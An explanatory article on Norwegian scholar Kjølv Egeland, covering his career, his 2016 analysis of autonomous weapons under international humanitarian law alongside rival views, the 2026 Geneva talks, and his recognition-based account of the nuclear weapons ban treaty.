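# Kjølv Egeland: Norwegian scholar of nuclear and humanitarian disarmament

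## Who is Kjølv Egeland, and where has he worked?

Kjølv Egeland is a Norwegian political scientist who studies nuclear disarmament, above all the diplomacy that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. He wrote his Oxford doctorate, and later a book, on that diplomacy. In 2016 he published an article on the laws of war and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He now works at NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that monitors the world for nuclear test explosions.

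### The law and the treaties he writes about

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how states and armed groups fight wars, including whom and what they may attack and with which weapons. It applies once fighting has begun, whichever side started it. For example, attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and may not use weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. IHL mainly covers conduct in war and does not generally require states to give up stockpiled weapons, so governments negotiate disarmament treaties to do that.

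Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Its model cases are the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Both times, willing governments worked with campaigners and the Red Cross to write a ban without waiting for the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined either treaty. Norway was prominent in both efforts.

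The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members undertake to pursue talks on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for the talks to succeed. In his doctoral thesis, *The Road to Prohibition*, Egeland (2017) writes that the five may "implicitly" possess nuclear weapons for an unspecified period. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but the NPT does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states.

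The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans every state that joins from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. At the United Nations in New York, 122 states adopted it on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations. A treaty binds only its members, so the TPNW has not obliged any state to dismantle a warhead. Egeland built his career on studying why so many governments wanted the treaty anyway.

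### Oslo, Berlin and Oxford

Egeland took a BA in international relations and an MPhil in peace and conflict studies, both at the University of Oslo, according to Medact, a British organisation of health workers that campaigns against nuclear weapons. He also studied at the Freie Universität in Berlin. He took his doctorate, a DPhil in international relations, at Wadham College, Oxford, where Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a professor of international relations, supervised him. He dated the thesis December 2017, but wrote in the author's note to a later article on the TPNW that he completed the degree in February 2018. This is presumably why some of his biographies give 2017 and others 2018.

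The thesis runs to just under 100,000 words and covers 1968 to 2017. Egeland used library collections of the Red Cross in Geneva and the United Nations in New York, and he interviewed diplomats, politicians and campaigners. He asked why governments kept adding conferences, committees and treaties to the machinery of nuclear disarmament, although multilateral negotiations had never led directly to the dismantling of a single warhead. His answer was that states without nuclear weapons were demanding recognition as equals. *The Struggle for Abolition* (Egeland, 2025) covers the same history and continues it to 2021, and two of its chapter titles come straight from the thesis.

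### The International Law and Policy Institute

Egeland came to the subject through his job as an adviser at the International Law and Policy Institute (ILPI) in Oslo, in the years before he finished his thesis. The institute did legal research and policy analysis, and organised meetings for diplomats, officials and campaigners. According to Medact, he worked in its Center for International Humanitarian Law, which helps explain why he has published on autonomous weapons although he has written mostly on nuclear ones. The post also fits his other early work, including a March 2016 article he co-wrote for the American magazine *Arms Control Today* on whether international law had a "legal gap" on nuclear weapons.

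Sources give different dates for this job. Egeland's thesis acknowledgements mention 2013 to 2016. *Kjølv Egeland*, his contributor profile at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, gives 2013 to 2017. *Security in a Nuclear-Armed World* (Pelopidas and Egeland, 2021), the outline of a course the two men taught in Paris, gives 2014 to 2017. The thesis may not conflict with the profile, since Egeland was thanking colleagues for what they taught him between 2013 and 2016, not stating his dates of employment. Whichever dates are right, the job probably overlapped with his doctorate.

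Egeland wrote that his colleagues "inducted" him "into the world of multilateral nuclear diplomacy", and he singled out Gro Nystuen and Torbjørn Graff Hugo. Both were central to ILPI's Nuclear Weapons Project, which the Norwegian foreign ministry funded and which ILPI described in its *Progress Report for 2013 and Planned Activities for first half of 2014*. Nystuen was one of the project's two directors, and Hugo was one of five advisers who spent between 30 and 70 per cent of their working hours on it. Egeland is not among the core staff ILPI named for 2013, so there is no basis for calling him one of the project's architects.

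The project cost just over 7.5 million kroner in 2013 (about 1.3 million US dollars at the time), including about 6 million for labour. The money paid for research and for organising meetings. In January 2013 the staff held a closed seminar in Nyon, Switzerland, with diplomats from Austria, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland, to prepare for a conference in Oslo that March on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. In July they met with 21 people in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, to discuss, among other things, whether a treaty to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons was viable. Roundtables in Lagos and Nairobi followed, with about 40 participants from African governments, research institutions and other organisations. In New York, during the UN's autumn session on disarmament, the staff held regional breakfasts for diplomats, two of which were poorly attended.

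Publications accompanied the meetings. *About a Ban* discussed the pros and cons of a prohibition and how it would fit with the NPT. *Counting to Zero* tracked what individual countries had said and done about nuclear weapons, and ILPI expected governments and campaigners to use it as a political tool. Cambridge University Press was due to publish a book on nuclear weapons under international law.

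ILPI's stated objective for early 2014 was to contribute to the elimination of nuclear weapons through factual analysis, public outreach and support for partners in developing countries. One of its aims was to further the legal discussion of "a future prohibition". It worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main civil society coalition behind the ban, and lent key staff to Norway's foreign ministry to help plan a conference. Norway is a member of NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence, and ILPI planned to use its Norwegian government grant partly to stir up debate about that reliance, both in Norway and among its allies.

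Egeland's history of how the TPNW came about therefore partly covers events in which his own employer took part. This gave him access and a feel for how the meetings worked, but it also gives readers reason to check whether he is kinder to the ban's supporters than to its critics. He disclosed the connection, and the thesis is not a campaign document. One of its main findings is that earlier rounds of institution-building helped to stabilise nuclear inequality, despite the hopes states had for them.

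### Paris

In 2018 Egeland became a fellow of the Norwegian Academy of International Law in Oslo. He wrote under this affiliation for the European Leadership Network that July, arguing that fears of the NPT's imminent collapse were unfounded. His author page at Just Security, an American online forum on law and security, lists the fellowship alongside a research post at Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris.

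He worked there at the Center for International Studies (CERI), which was founded in 1952 and is France's main research centre on international relations and the politics of particular regions. According to *CERI*, an entry in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's directory of European research institutes, he started as a lecturer and visiting scholar and had by then advised several governments on nuclear policy as a consultant. In September 2019 he was to begin a two-year Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries, with a project on strategic narratives and the nuclear order. His mentor was Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist whom he had thanked in his thesis. Pelopidas (2025) valued the fellowship at 184,000 euros in his curriculum vitae.

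Pelopidas was the founding director of Nuclear Knowledges, a research programme at CERI known until 2019 as the Chair of Excellence in Security Studies. Its funding rules were very different from ILPI's arrangement. The programme refuses money from both those with a stake in nuclear weapons and antinuclear activists, according to *Benoît Pelopidas* by CISAC, the Stanford centre where he is an affiliate. It accepts only grants that other scholars have judged on academic merit. The issue evidently mattered to Egeland, who later wrote an article with Pelopidas about research funding and conflicts of interest in the analysis of nuclear weapons policy. They also wrote about European nuclear weapons, what Europeans believe about the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the limits of trying to make nuclear arsenals safer without getting rid of them.

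The two also taught a course together in the spring of 2021. It covered what makes a weapon nuclear, why states acquire such weapons, why nobody has used one in war since 1945, and what is at stake in the dispute over the ban treaty. The reading list included histories of the Cuban missile crisis, standard works on deterrence, critiques of the whole nuclear order, and several of Egeland's own articles.

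He stayed at CERI after the two-year fellowship, spending four years there in all as a postdoctoral researcher, according to *Kjølv Egeland*, a profile from the Paris Institute for Advanced Study. He had already moved back to Norway by October 2024, when he spent a week at the institute working with four other scholars on theories of how disarmament might come about.

### NORSAR

Egeland now works at NORSAR, an unusual employer for a political scientist. It began in 1968 as a seismological observatory and is now an independent research foundation, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. NORSAR runs seismic arrays, which are groups of sensors that show where a wave came from by small differences in when it reaches each sensor. The arrays detect both earthquakes and underground explosions, and telling them apart is a large part of the work. NORSAR's *Test-Ban Treaty*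 describes monitoring compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement against all nuclear test explosions, as the institute's most important task.

NORSAR's staff list, as of August 2026, includes Egeland as a senior research scientist, among colleagues who are mostly seismologists, geophysicists and engineers. It lists his interests as arms control, conceptions of risk and the history of nuclear testing. The list doesn't give his starting date, but he may have joined around 2023. His four years in Paris, which began in September 2019, would have ended then, and he has been on the Norwegian delegation to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification since that year. The countries in that partnership are working out how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled its warheads without learning how to build one. Egeland has also worked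 with the UN's disarmament research institute, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network.

Some of his current writing is much more practical than his thesis. A newer version of the European Leadership Network's page on him lists a policy brief by Ben Dando, Egeland and Sebastian Schutte on how to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine. Drawing on NORSAR's real-time monitoring of the war in 2022, they found that sensors that detect explosions through the ground and air had become a cost-effective way to supplement, and in some cases replace, other monitoring technologies. Moving to NORSAR also brought Egeland closer to government again. Dando heads NORSAR's verification work on behalf of the Norwegian foreign ministry, which had also funded the nuclear project at ILPI.

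### Prizes

Egeland won the Ingrid Aune Memorial Prize in 2020, while he was in Paris. Aune was a Norwegian politician who died in 2019 at 33. A foundation in her memory awards the prize each year for journalism or scholarship that draws attention to the causes she championed. PRIO (2022), the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists these as disarmament, peace work, gender equality and the rights of women in conflict areas. Egeland's work fits the first of these, and Sciences Po's *Kjølv Egeland Awarded the Ingrid Aune Memorial Prize* highlights his research on disarmament institutions. He was also a finalist in 2020 for the early career award of *International Affairs*, a British journal.

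Egeland then won the Bernard Brodie Prize, named after one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, in 2022 for "A Theory of Nuclear Disarmament", an article on the conditions under which states might give up nuclear weapons. The journal *Contemporary Security Policy* awards the prize each year to the best article it published in the previous year, chosen by a jury of editorial board members, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *2026 Bernard Brodie Prize Shortlist Includes CCDP’s Sara Hellmüller and Bilal Salaymeh* (2025). Unlike the Aune prize, which rewards work for a cause, it is decided by specialists in security studies, many of whom do not share Egeland's hopes for abolition.

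## What did he argue about autonomous weapons?

Egeland wrote *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law*, an article in the 2016 volume of the *Nordic Journal of International Law*, while working at ILPI. In the abstract, he finds it "difficult to imagine" how an algorithm could implement international humanitarian law, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require decisions that arguably nobody can quantify. He also argues that existing law in many ways presupposes "responsible human agency". A brief search found no later publication by him on autonomous weapons.

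Egeland joined a debate that was a few years old. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against autonomous weapons, in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Michael Schmitt, who then headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, was on the other side of the debate. In *Out of the loop*, he and Thurnher called the report "a scathing critique" that had sparked a lively debate. Egeland wrote that some people believed military robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, while others thought this highly unlikely and wanted a ban. The critics feared that the machines would fail to tell soldiers from civilians and would make governments quicker to use force. Egeland took "a bird's-eye look" at the law, and his abstract does not call for a ban.

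Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, has since made one of the most thorough cases for autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that they will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. In the sections on distinction and proportionality, he responds to Human Rights Watch and various academics without naming Egeland, but his arguments bear directly on what Egeland wrote.

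### The three rules

All three rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction (Article 48) requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who have surrendered, but they may attack civilians for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.

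The proportionality rule (Article 51) applies when an attack on a legitimate target will also hurt civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker therefore has to estimate both the advantage and the harm, and judge whether the harm is excessive.

Article 57 requires an attacker to take precautions to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

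Proportionality is the hardest of the three to automate, as a hypothetical case shows. An armed group parks a truck with a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. A commander's staff estimate that a missile would destroy the launcher and kill about four residents. Software can help with that estimate, since militaries already have methods for predicting collateral damage. The military advantage is harder to assess. Destroying the launcher matters a great deal if it is the group's last one and an offensive starts tomorrow, but much less if the group has thirty more. The commander must then decide whether four deaths would be excessive relative to that advantage.

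Suppose a programmer tries to write this as a formula. Let D be the expected number of civilian deaths, A the military advantage on some scale, and k the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The weapon may attack only if D is no greater than k × A. If the launcher scores 2 and k is 3, the limit is six deaths and the weapon attacks. If k is 1, the limit is two and it does not. The treaty specifies neither the scale nor the value of k, so the programmer would have to make them up. This is presumably the sort of decision Egeland had in mind.

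The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed getting around the problem by comparing the number of lives an attack would take with the number it would save. Heller rejects this, although it would help his case. He accepts that an attack's harms and benefits are often too different to compare mathematically, for example when a commander must weigh the loss of vital civilian infrastructure against one enemy tank and its crew of four. Heller defends the weapons, but he agrees with Egeland on the narrow point that proportionality can't be reduced to a sum.

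### Does a machine need a formula?

A machine might still be able to apply the rule. Egeland wrote of implementing the law "by algorithm", which suggests written instructions, but systems that learn from data don't need them. Engineers can train software to recognise a uniform without defining one, by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Today's language models can likewise discuss the merits of a planned attack without an explicit value for k. Human commanders have no formula either, and the law allows them to decide.

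But the labels have to come from human judgments. People mostly agree on which pictures show a uniform. For proportionality, the engineers would have to use commanders' past decisions or military lawyers' opinions, and these people disagree. A system trained on their answers would learn some weighting of civilian lives against military advantage, but nobody would have chosen that weighting, and it would be hard to find out what it was. Egeland's argument is therefore much stronger for proportionality than for distinction.

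Heller is strongest on distinction. Critics often say that a weapon would have to read people's intentions, and he replies that the legal tests usually depend only on outwardly visible facts. Combatants in uniform are lawful targets whatever they are thinking, so identifying them means recognising their clothing. Soldiers surrender in one of a few ways, such as laying down their arms and raising their hands or waving a white flag. Even for civilians who join the fighting, the usual test is what they do, such as firing at the enemy, marking targets, or carrying ammunition to the front line.

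He tests this on a case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are recognisably toys, he thinks a machine would spot this at least as well as a person. If they look real and nothing the mother shouts makes clear that they are toys, he concedes that a human would be better placed to understand her fear and see that the children are playing. But he adds that a soldier may well shoot if he is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend and is terrified of dying.

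Heller's figures for machines are less impressive than they look. One Chinese company's software sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, and a commercial security product recognises some types of gun with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield test, and 95 per cent is not very good when few of the people in view are fighters. Suppose a system that is right 95 per cent of the time checks 1,000 people, ten of whom carry rifles. It will correctly flag nine or ten of those, and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five in six of the people it flags will be unarmed. Better software would improve this, but somebody must still decide how certain an identification must be before the weapon fires, which in effect decides how many innocent people it may shoot. So even distinction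 requires a judgment of the sort Egeland described, though a smaller one.

Heller grants that machines will struggle to judge proportionality in some settings, and he quotes Schmitt's view from 2013 that they were unlikely "in the near future" to make robust assessments of military advantage. But he thinks soldiers are no better at it, and that a weapon only needs to do as well as they do. He adds that the problem often doesn't arise, because there may be no civilians nearby, as in an attack on a submarine, or the target may be so valuable that only massive civilian harm would be excessive. He also argues that accurate weapons cause less incidental damage. He even says that an attack by a tiny drone that kills one person with a small charge will always be proportionate if it is aimed at a military objective, because the expected harm to civilians is zero, though this is true only if the drone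 has found the right person.

Comparing machines with soldiers is reasonable, and Egeland's abstract leaves the comparison out. But the comparison works much better for distinction, where someone can check afterwards whether the person killed was a fighter. If lawyers cannot agree on the right answer in the case of the rocket launcher, they cannot count how often a machine or a human gets such cases right. The exhausted recruit is also the wrong comparison for many of these decisions, because staff officers make them at a headquarters with time to think and a lawyer to consult.

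The pace of AI development weakens Egeland's argument. As late as 2023, Heller himself wrote that giving a machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he thought was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than that suggests, so an argument based on what machines cannot do has to be rechecked every year or so. But an autonomous weapon carries its own sensors and processors, which are far weaker than the computers at a headquarters, so the most capable models are not necessarily the ones choosing targets.

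### When does the attacker have to check?

The point about processing power comes from Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, whose main subject is the rule on precautions. Earlier automated weapons mostly shot at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. The Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980, is the usual example. Sari expects AI to spread autonomous targeting to many more kinds of target and place, making it much more important to check what the weapon is about to hit. He doesn't mention Egeland when he introduces the problem.

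In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. The operator of an ordinary weapon can do all this before firing, but the operator of an autonomous one may specify only a type of enemy vehicle and an area to search, so there is no particular vehicle to verify yet. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty when the weapon is switched on, because the duty applies to the specific target the weapon later selects.

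The proportionality judgment then has to wait too, because attackers can weigh the harm from hitting a military target only once they know it is one. In the launcher example, an operator who sends out a weapon to hunt for such trucks does not know whether it will find one beside a block of flats or in an empty field.

This puts the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in a difficult position. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch, and holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If Sari is right about timing, both conditions can be met only if a person is still there to check when the weapon finds its target, and a weapon that waits for that check is hardly autonomous. But people still choose the category of target and the weapon looks for an instance of it, so Sari thinks the useful question is how they divide the work.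 This makes the problem more tractable than it seems in Egeland's abstract, where the choice appears to be between a human decision and an algorithm.

### Who answers for the attack?

Egeland's claim about human agency doesn't depend on what machines can do, because the law would still have been written for people even if a weapon applied all three rules flawlessly. The law's text gives him some support, since it places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made a similar point in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law".

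Egeland's phrase leaves open what the law presupposes, and therefore how much his argument rules out. If the law requires only that some person be responsible, the commander who launches the weapon can be that person, and autonomous weapons are compatible with IHL. If it requires a person to make each judgment about each target, most uses of these weapons against people would be unlawful.

Heller takes the permissive view. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. He points out that such weapons are not new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has dropped it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay in deep water and fired at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. He also argues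 that lawyers have exaggerated the "accountability gap", and that criminal responsibility works in much the same way for autonomous weapons as for human soldiers.

His naval examples are easy cases, because whoever laid a CAPTOR mine could be fairly sure that anything it hit would be a Soviet submarine. Nobody can be that sure of what a weapon will encounter in a city. If a commander sends out a well-tested system and it misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier and destroys it, there may be nobody to prosecute, since neither the commander nor the programmers intended this or had any particular reason to expect it. Heller could fairly answer that the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake. But some soldiers who fire on a bus are reckless or malicious, and a court can try them. A machine can't be reckless or malicious, so an attack that might have been a crime if a soldier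 had carried it out is an accident unless someone was at fault in building or launching the machine.

Heller's position also has some tension in it. If the weapon is only an instrument, it can't comply with the law any more than a rifle can, and compliance is up to the people who use it. Yet much of his article compares how well machines and soldiers will comply. Comparing their error rates makes sense, but it doesn't settle who has the duty to comply. On Heller's own account, that is always a human being, which is close to what Egeland wrote.

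The claim about agency also has a weakness, because a law can assume human attackers without requiring them. The drafters of 1977 wrote for human attackers because humans carried out attacks, and the Mark 46 torpedo had by then been in service for well over a decade. Neither fact by itself settles whether the law permits weapons that choose among targets on land. States could also change the law to allow for machines or to exclude them.

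Some opponents turn to ethics for a firmer basis for their objection. Hinds called life-and-death decisions by algorithm "a moral red line", a problem that better technology cannot fix. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine without morality or mortality cannot do justice to the gravity of such a decision, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller admits that there is no way to rebut these arguments, because people either accept the premises or do not. He thinks most people would give them up if the machines killed fewer civilians.

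Egeland mentions that a government may go to war more readily if it can fight without losing its own soldiers. Heller finds this objection the most persuasive, though it lies outside IHL. He thinks critics have understated the danger, since weapons that spare civilians would also make war easier to choose, but he notes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### The talks in Geneva

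Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and a group of experts on the subject. These weapons are usually defined as ones that select and attack a target without human intervention. The chair's working text of June 2026, which Sari quotes, adds identifying the target to that definition. Support for a treaty had been growing. In 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That year, 96 states attended separate consultations at the United Nations in New York.

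Before the convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). NPR reported that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed discussing optional guidelines for five years. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

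The members reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be seen as falling short, because the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty.

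Heller wrote in 2023 that armed forces had already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Both sides in Ukraine also had such weapons, he wrote, though it was unclear whether anyone there had let them operate without supervision. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider leaving the consensus process and negotiating elsewhere, as willing governments did with landmines and cluster munitions, and later with nuclear weapons.

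## How does he explain the treaty banning nuclear weapons?

When the TPNW passed in July 2017, experienced diplomats cheered and some jumped up and down behind their desks, although no nuclear-armed state had taken part in the talks. Their reaction adds to the puzzle Egeland addresses in his thesis, which is why governments kept building disarmament institutions when every cut in warheads had come from one government acting alone or from a deal between two. He argues that governments without the bomb wanted recognition as equals, and he offers a theory of when that demand becomes too strong to contain.

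### Equal in waiting

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other governments objected that a ban only for states without the bomb would write an existing inequality of power into law. The superpowers made concessions. Under the NPT, members promised disarmament talks (Article VI), would hold a review conference after five years, could withdraw in an emergency, and would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty.

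Egeland thinks Article VI offered almost no protection against nuclear attack, but it let governments without the bomb describe themselves as "equal in waiting". He cites Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1966 that the non-nuclear states were, surprisingly, less interested in security guarantees than in proof that the nuclear powers were on a path to disarmament.

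The nuclear hierarchy that resulted has three tiers. The five nuclear-weapon states are at the top. Below them are their allies, which may not own nuclear weapons but can rely on another state's for protection and even host them. The non-aligned states at the bottom gave up nuclear weapons and got no such protection. Egeland argues that a state's tier predicts its disarmament policy better than its humanitarian reputation does. Norway, Canada and Belgium have promoted humanitarian causes but opposed radical steps on nuclear weapons. Sweden, Egypt, Yugoslavia and India campaigned for abolition, although the first three each made substantial progress towards acquiring nuclear weapons at some point, and India acquired them.

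Egeland takes the idea of a struggle for recognition from Hegel and from modern philosophers such as Axel Honneth and Charles Taylor. On this view, people fight to have others acknowledge who they are, as well as to get things they want. To the objection that states have no feelings, Egeland argues that diplomats routinely talk and act as if states did, and that his theory needs nothing more. It can therefore apply even if a state's citizens have never heard of the conference where someone snubbed their ambassador.

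### How the cycle works

The cycle has four phases. In the first, stasis, governments work through existing forums but gradually lose patience, partly because the weapons remain year after year. The second is a critical juncture, a short period in which the nuclear powers can still restore confidence by making concessions. If they refuse, enough governments come to see the nuclear hierarchy as morally unacceptable. This third phase, the crisis of legitimacy, leads them to create new institutions or change old ones. In the fourth, the nuclear powers renew their promises, other governments accept the hierarchy again as a temporary arrangement, and the cycle restarts.

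The argument risks being circular, because if new institutions are the evidence for a crisis, the crisis cannot also explain them. Egeland recognises this and looks for other symptoms of crisis, such as talk of "nuclear apartheid", threats to leave the NPT, resistance to new non-proliferation rules, and excuses for countries that build a bomb. This helps, though he already knew when the institutions had changed when he read the speeches.

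He counts a change when governments add a legal obligation, open a new forum, let in new participants or alter the rules and customs, and he lists the changes from 1969 to 2017 in an annex. There were 11 between 1969 and 1978, ten of them in the last four years of that period, and another 11 between 2001 and 2017, ten of them from 2013 onwards. The changes clearly cluster, but the totals are less reliable than they look because one event can count as several changes. The TPNW, for example, counts as three, while the founding of a UN research institute counts as one.

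For the history, he used UN and conference records, memoirs, and government papers released under freedom of information laws. His 22 interviews averaged about an hour, and he tried not to steer interviewees towards the subject of respect. He also observed the diplomacy in person at conferences in New York, Geneva and Vienna and at regional meetings in the Philippines, Zambia and Jamaica. Part of this was paid work for ILPI, whose clients included Norway, Ireland, Austria and Mexico. Austria and Mexico each hosted one of the conferences he later analysed.

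### The first wave, 1975–1978

The trouble began with agreements that were supposed to show good faith, such as SALT I, the 1972 deal in which the superpowers capped their strategic missiles and limited their missile defences. Non-aligned governments complained that it was not disarmament and that the superpowers had negotiated it in secret. The superpowers were also permanent co-chairs of the disarmament forum in Geneva, where they put off the comprehensive nuclear test ban that most other governments wanted.

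The NPT's members met in May 1975 for the first review conference, which Egeland treats as the critical juncture. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles led the non-aligned side, which proposed three additional protocols to the treaty. One would have required the nuclear powers to stop underground tests for ten years once the NPT had 100 members (it had 91), and for three more years each time another five joined. The nuclear powers had agreed beforehand in London to steer discussion from political questions to technical ones, and the superpowers refused even minor gestures. Halfway through the conference, the United States set off a 380-kiloton bomb under Nevada, about 25 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The conference ended without a negotiated declaration. Nigeria had threatened to leave the treaty, and Yugoslavia announced that it would re-examine its membership.

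Yugoslavia stayed, and three months later its delegation proposed a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament at a meeting of non-aligned states in Lima. Sixty-eight governments sponsored the resolution. The superpowers disliked it but could not stop it, so they let it pass without a vote.

The session opened on 23 May 1978 and lasted more than five weeks. Campaign groups and research institutes took an active part, which the nuclear powers had prevented in 1975. Delegates revived the UN Disarmament Commission, a forum open to every member state, and set up a research institute. They replaced the Geneva forum with a new 40-member body, whose chair would rotate in alphabetical order. The nuclear powers also accepted a final document that tied non-proliferation to disarmament and recognised every state's right to take part as an equal in talks affecting its security. The British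 campaigner Philip Noel-Baker called the document "the greatest state paper of all time".

It was much less effective at getting rid of weapons. Stockpiles grew for almost another decade, and the superpowers, having lost the chair in Geneva, moved nearly all their serious bargaining into private talks. Enlarging the forum also made agreement harder, as its members had reason to expect. Before 1969 the eight non-aligned members made their proposals jointly, but after their number rose to 12 they seldom managed to. They pressed for more members anyway, which is some of Egeland's best evidence that they cared about standing as well as results.

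He also compares the reactions to the two SALT agreements, which were similar in scope and aims. Non-aligned governments scorned the first and welcomed the second, which the superpowers concluded in 1979. He attributes the difference to the special session. That may be right, but a second agreement was also evidence that the superpowers meant to keep limiting their weapons, which could also explain the warmer reaction.

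### From the test ban to the ban treaty

The second wave, from 1991 to 1999, followed the same course. At the 1990 review conference, the nuclear powers again refused to negotiate a comprehensive test ban. Non-aligned governments then took several confrontational steps. The best known was getting the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons could ever be legal. In 1995 the nuclear powers used pressure and promises to get the NPT, until then a temporary arrangement, extended indefinitely. A test-ban treaty followed in 1996, but India and Pakistan tested weapons and several NPT members threatened to leave. The crisis ended only in 2000, when the nuclear powers committed themselves "unequivocally" to eliminating their arsenals.

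By the early 2010s they were modernising those arsenals instead. In 2010 the NPT's members had agreed on a 64-point action plan, and their final document was the first in the treaty's history to mention the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using nuclear weapons. According to Nystuen and Egeland (2016) in *A ‘Legal Gap’?*, this stated the obvious, but it gave Norway grounds to call a conference on the subject. The humanitarian initiative grew out of that conference, in Oslo in March 2013, and two more in 2014, in Nayarit, Mexico, and in Vienna. The conferences drew more government delegations than the NPT's own preparatory meetings in those years. At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and by March 2016 more than 120 states had endorsed it.

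The nuclear powers are the experts in arguments about deterrence, but any government can speak about what a nuclear explosion would do to its people. The British scholar Nick Ritchie, who co-wrote an article with Egeland on the "diplomacy of resistance", had observed that security is an accepted subject in official debate, while prestige and humiliation are kept out of sight. The humanitarian initiative changed both the subject of the debate and where it took place. Nearly everyone Egeland interviewed thought the initiative was popular because it gave power to states without nuclear weapons. Many of them had worked for it, so they knew its appeal firsthand but were hardly neutral.

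The treaty negotiations took four weeks in 2017. On the first day the American ambassador to the UN argued against a ban in the lobby, alongside allied governments. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, because its parliament had insisted. Since most opponents did not take part, there was little to bargain over. Kazakhstan and Pacific island states, where nuclear powers had tested bombs, got a mention of the victims of testing into the preamble. Delegates disagreed about whether a nuclear-armed state should disarm before joining or join first and disarm by a deadline, so they allowed both. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. Many governments do not recognise Palestine as a state, and Egeland saw its delegation, one of the most active, as claiming the rank of a sovereign state by behaving like one.

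Norway fits the theory less well. As a NATO ally, it is in the middle tier, yet its government started the humanitarian initiative. Norway then boycotted the negotiations, as its place in the hierarchy would predict, but that place does not explain why it called the Oslo conference.

### Was there a gap in the law?

In its pledge, Austria assumed that there was a gap in international law. Some governments denied this, and others said the problem was that the nuclear powers were not obeying Article VI. While governments were still arguing about how to proceed, Nystuen and Egeland concluded that the gap was real, because chemical and biological weapons were explicitly and comprehensively banned and nuclear weapons were not.

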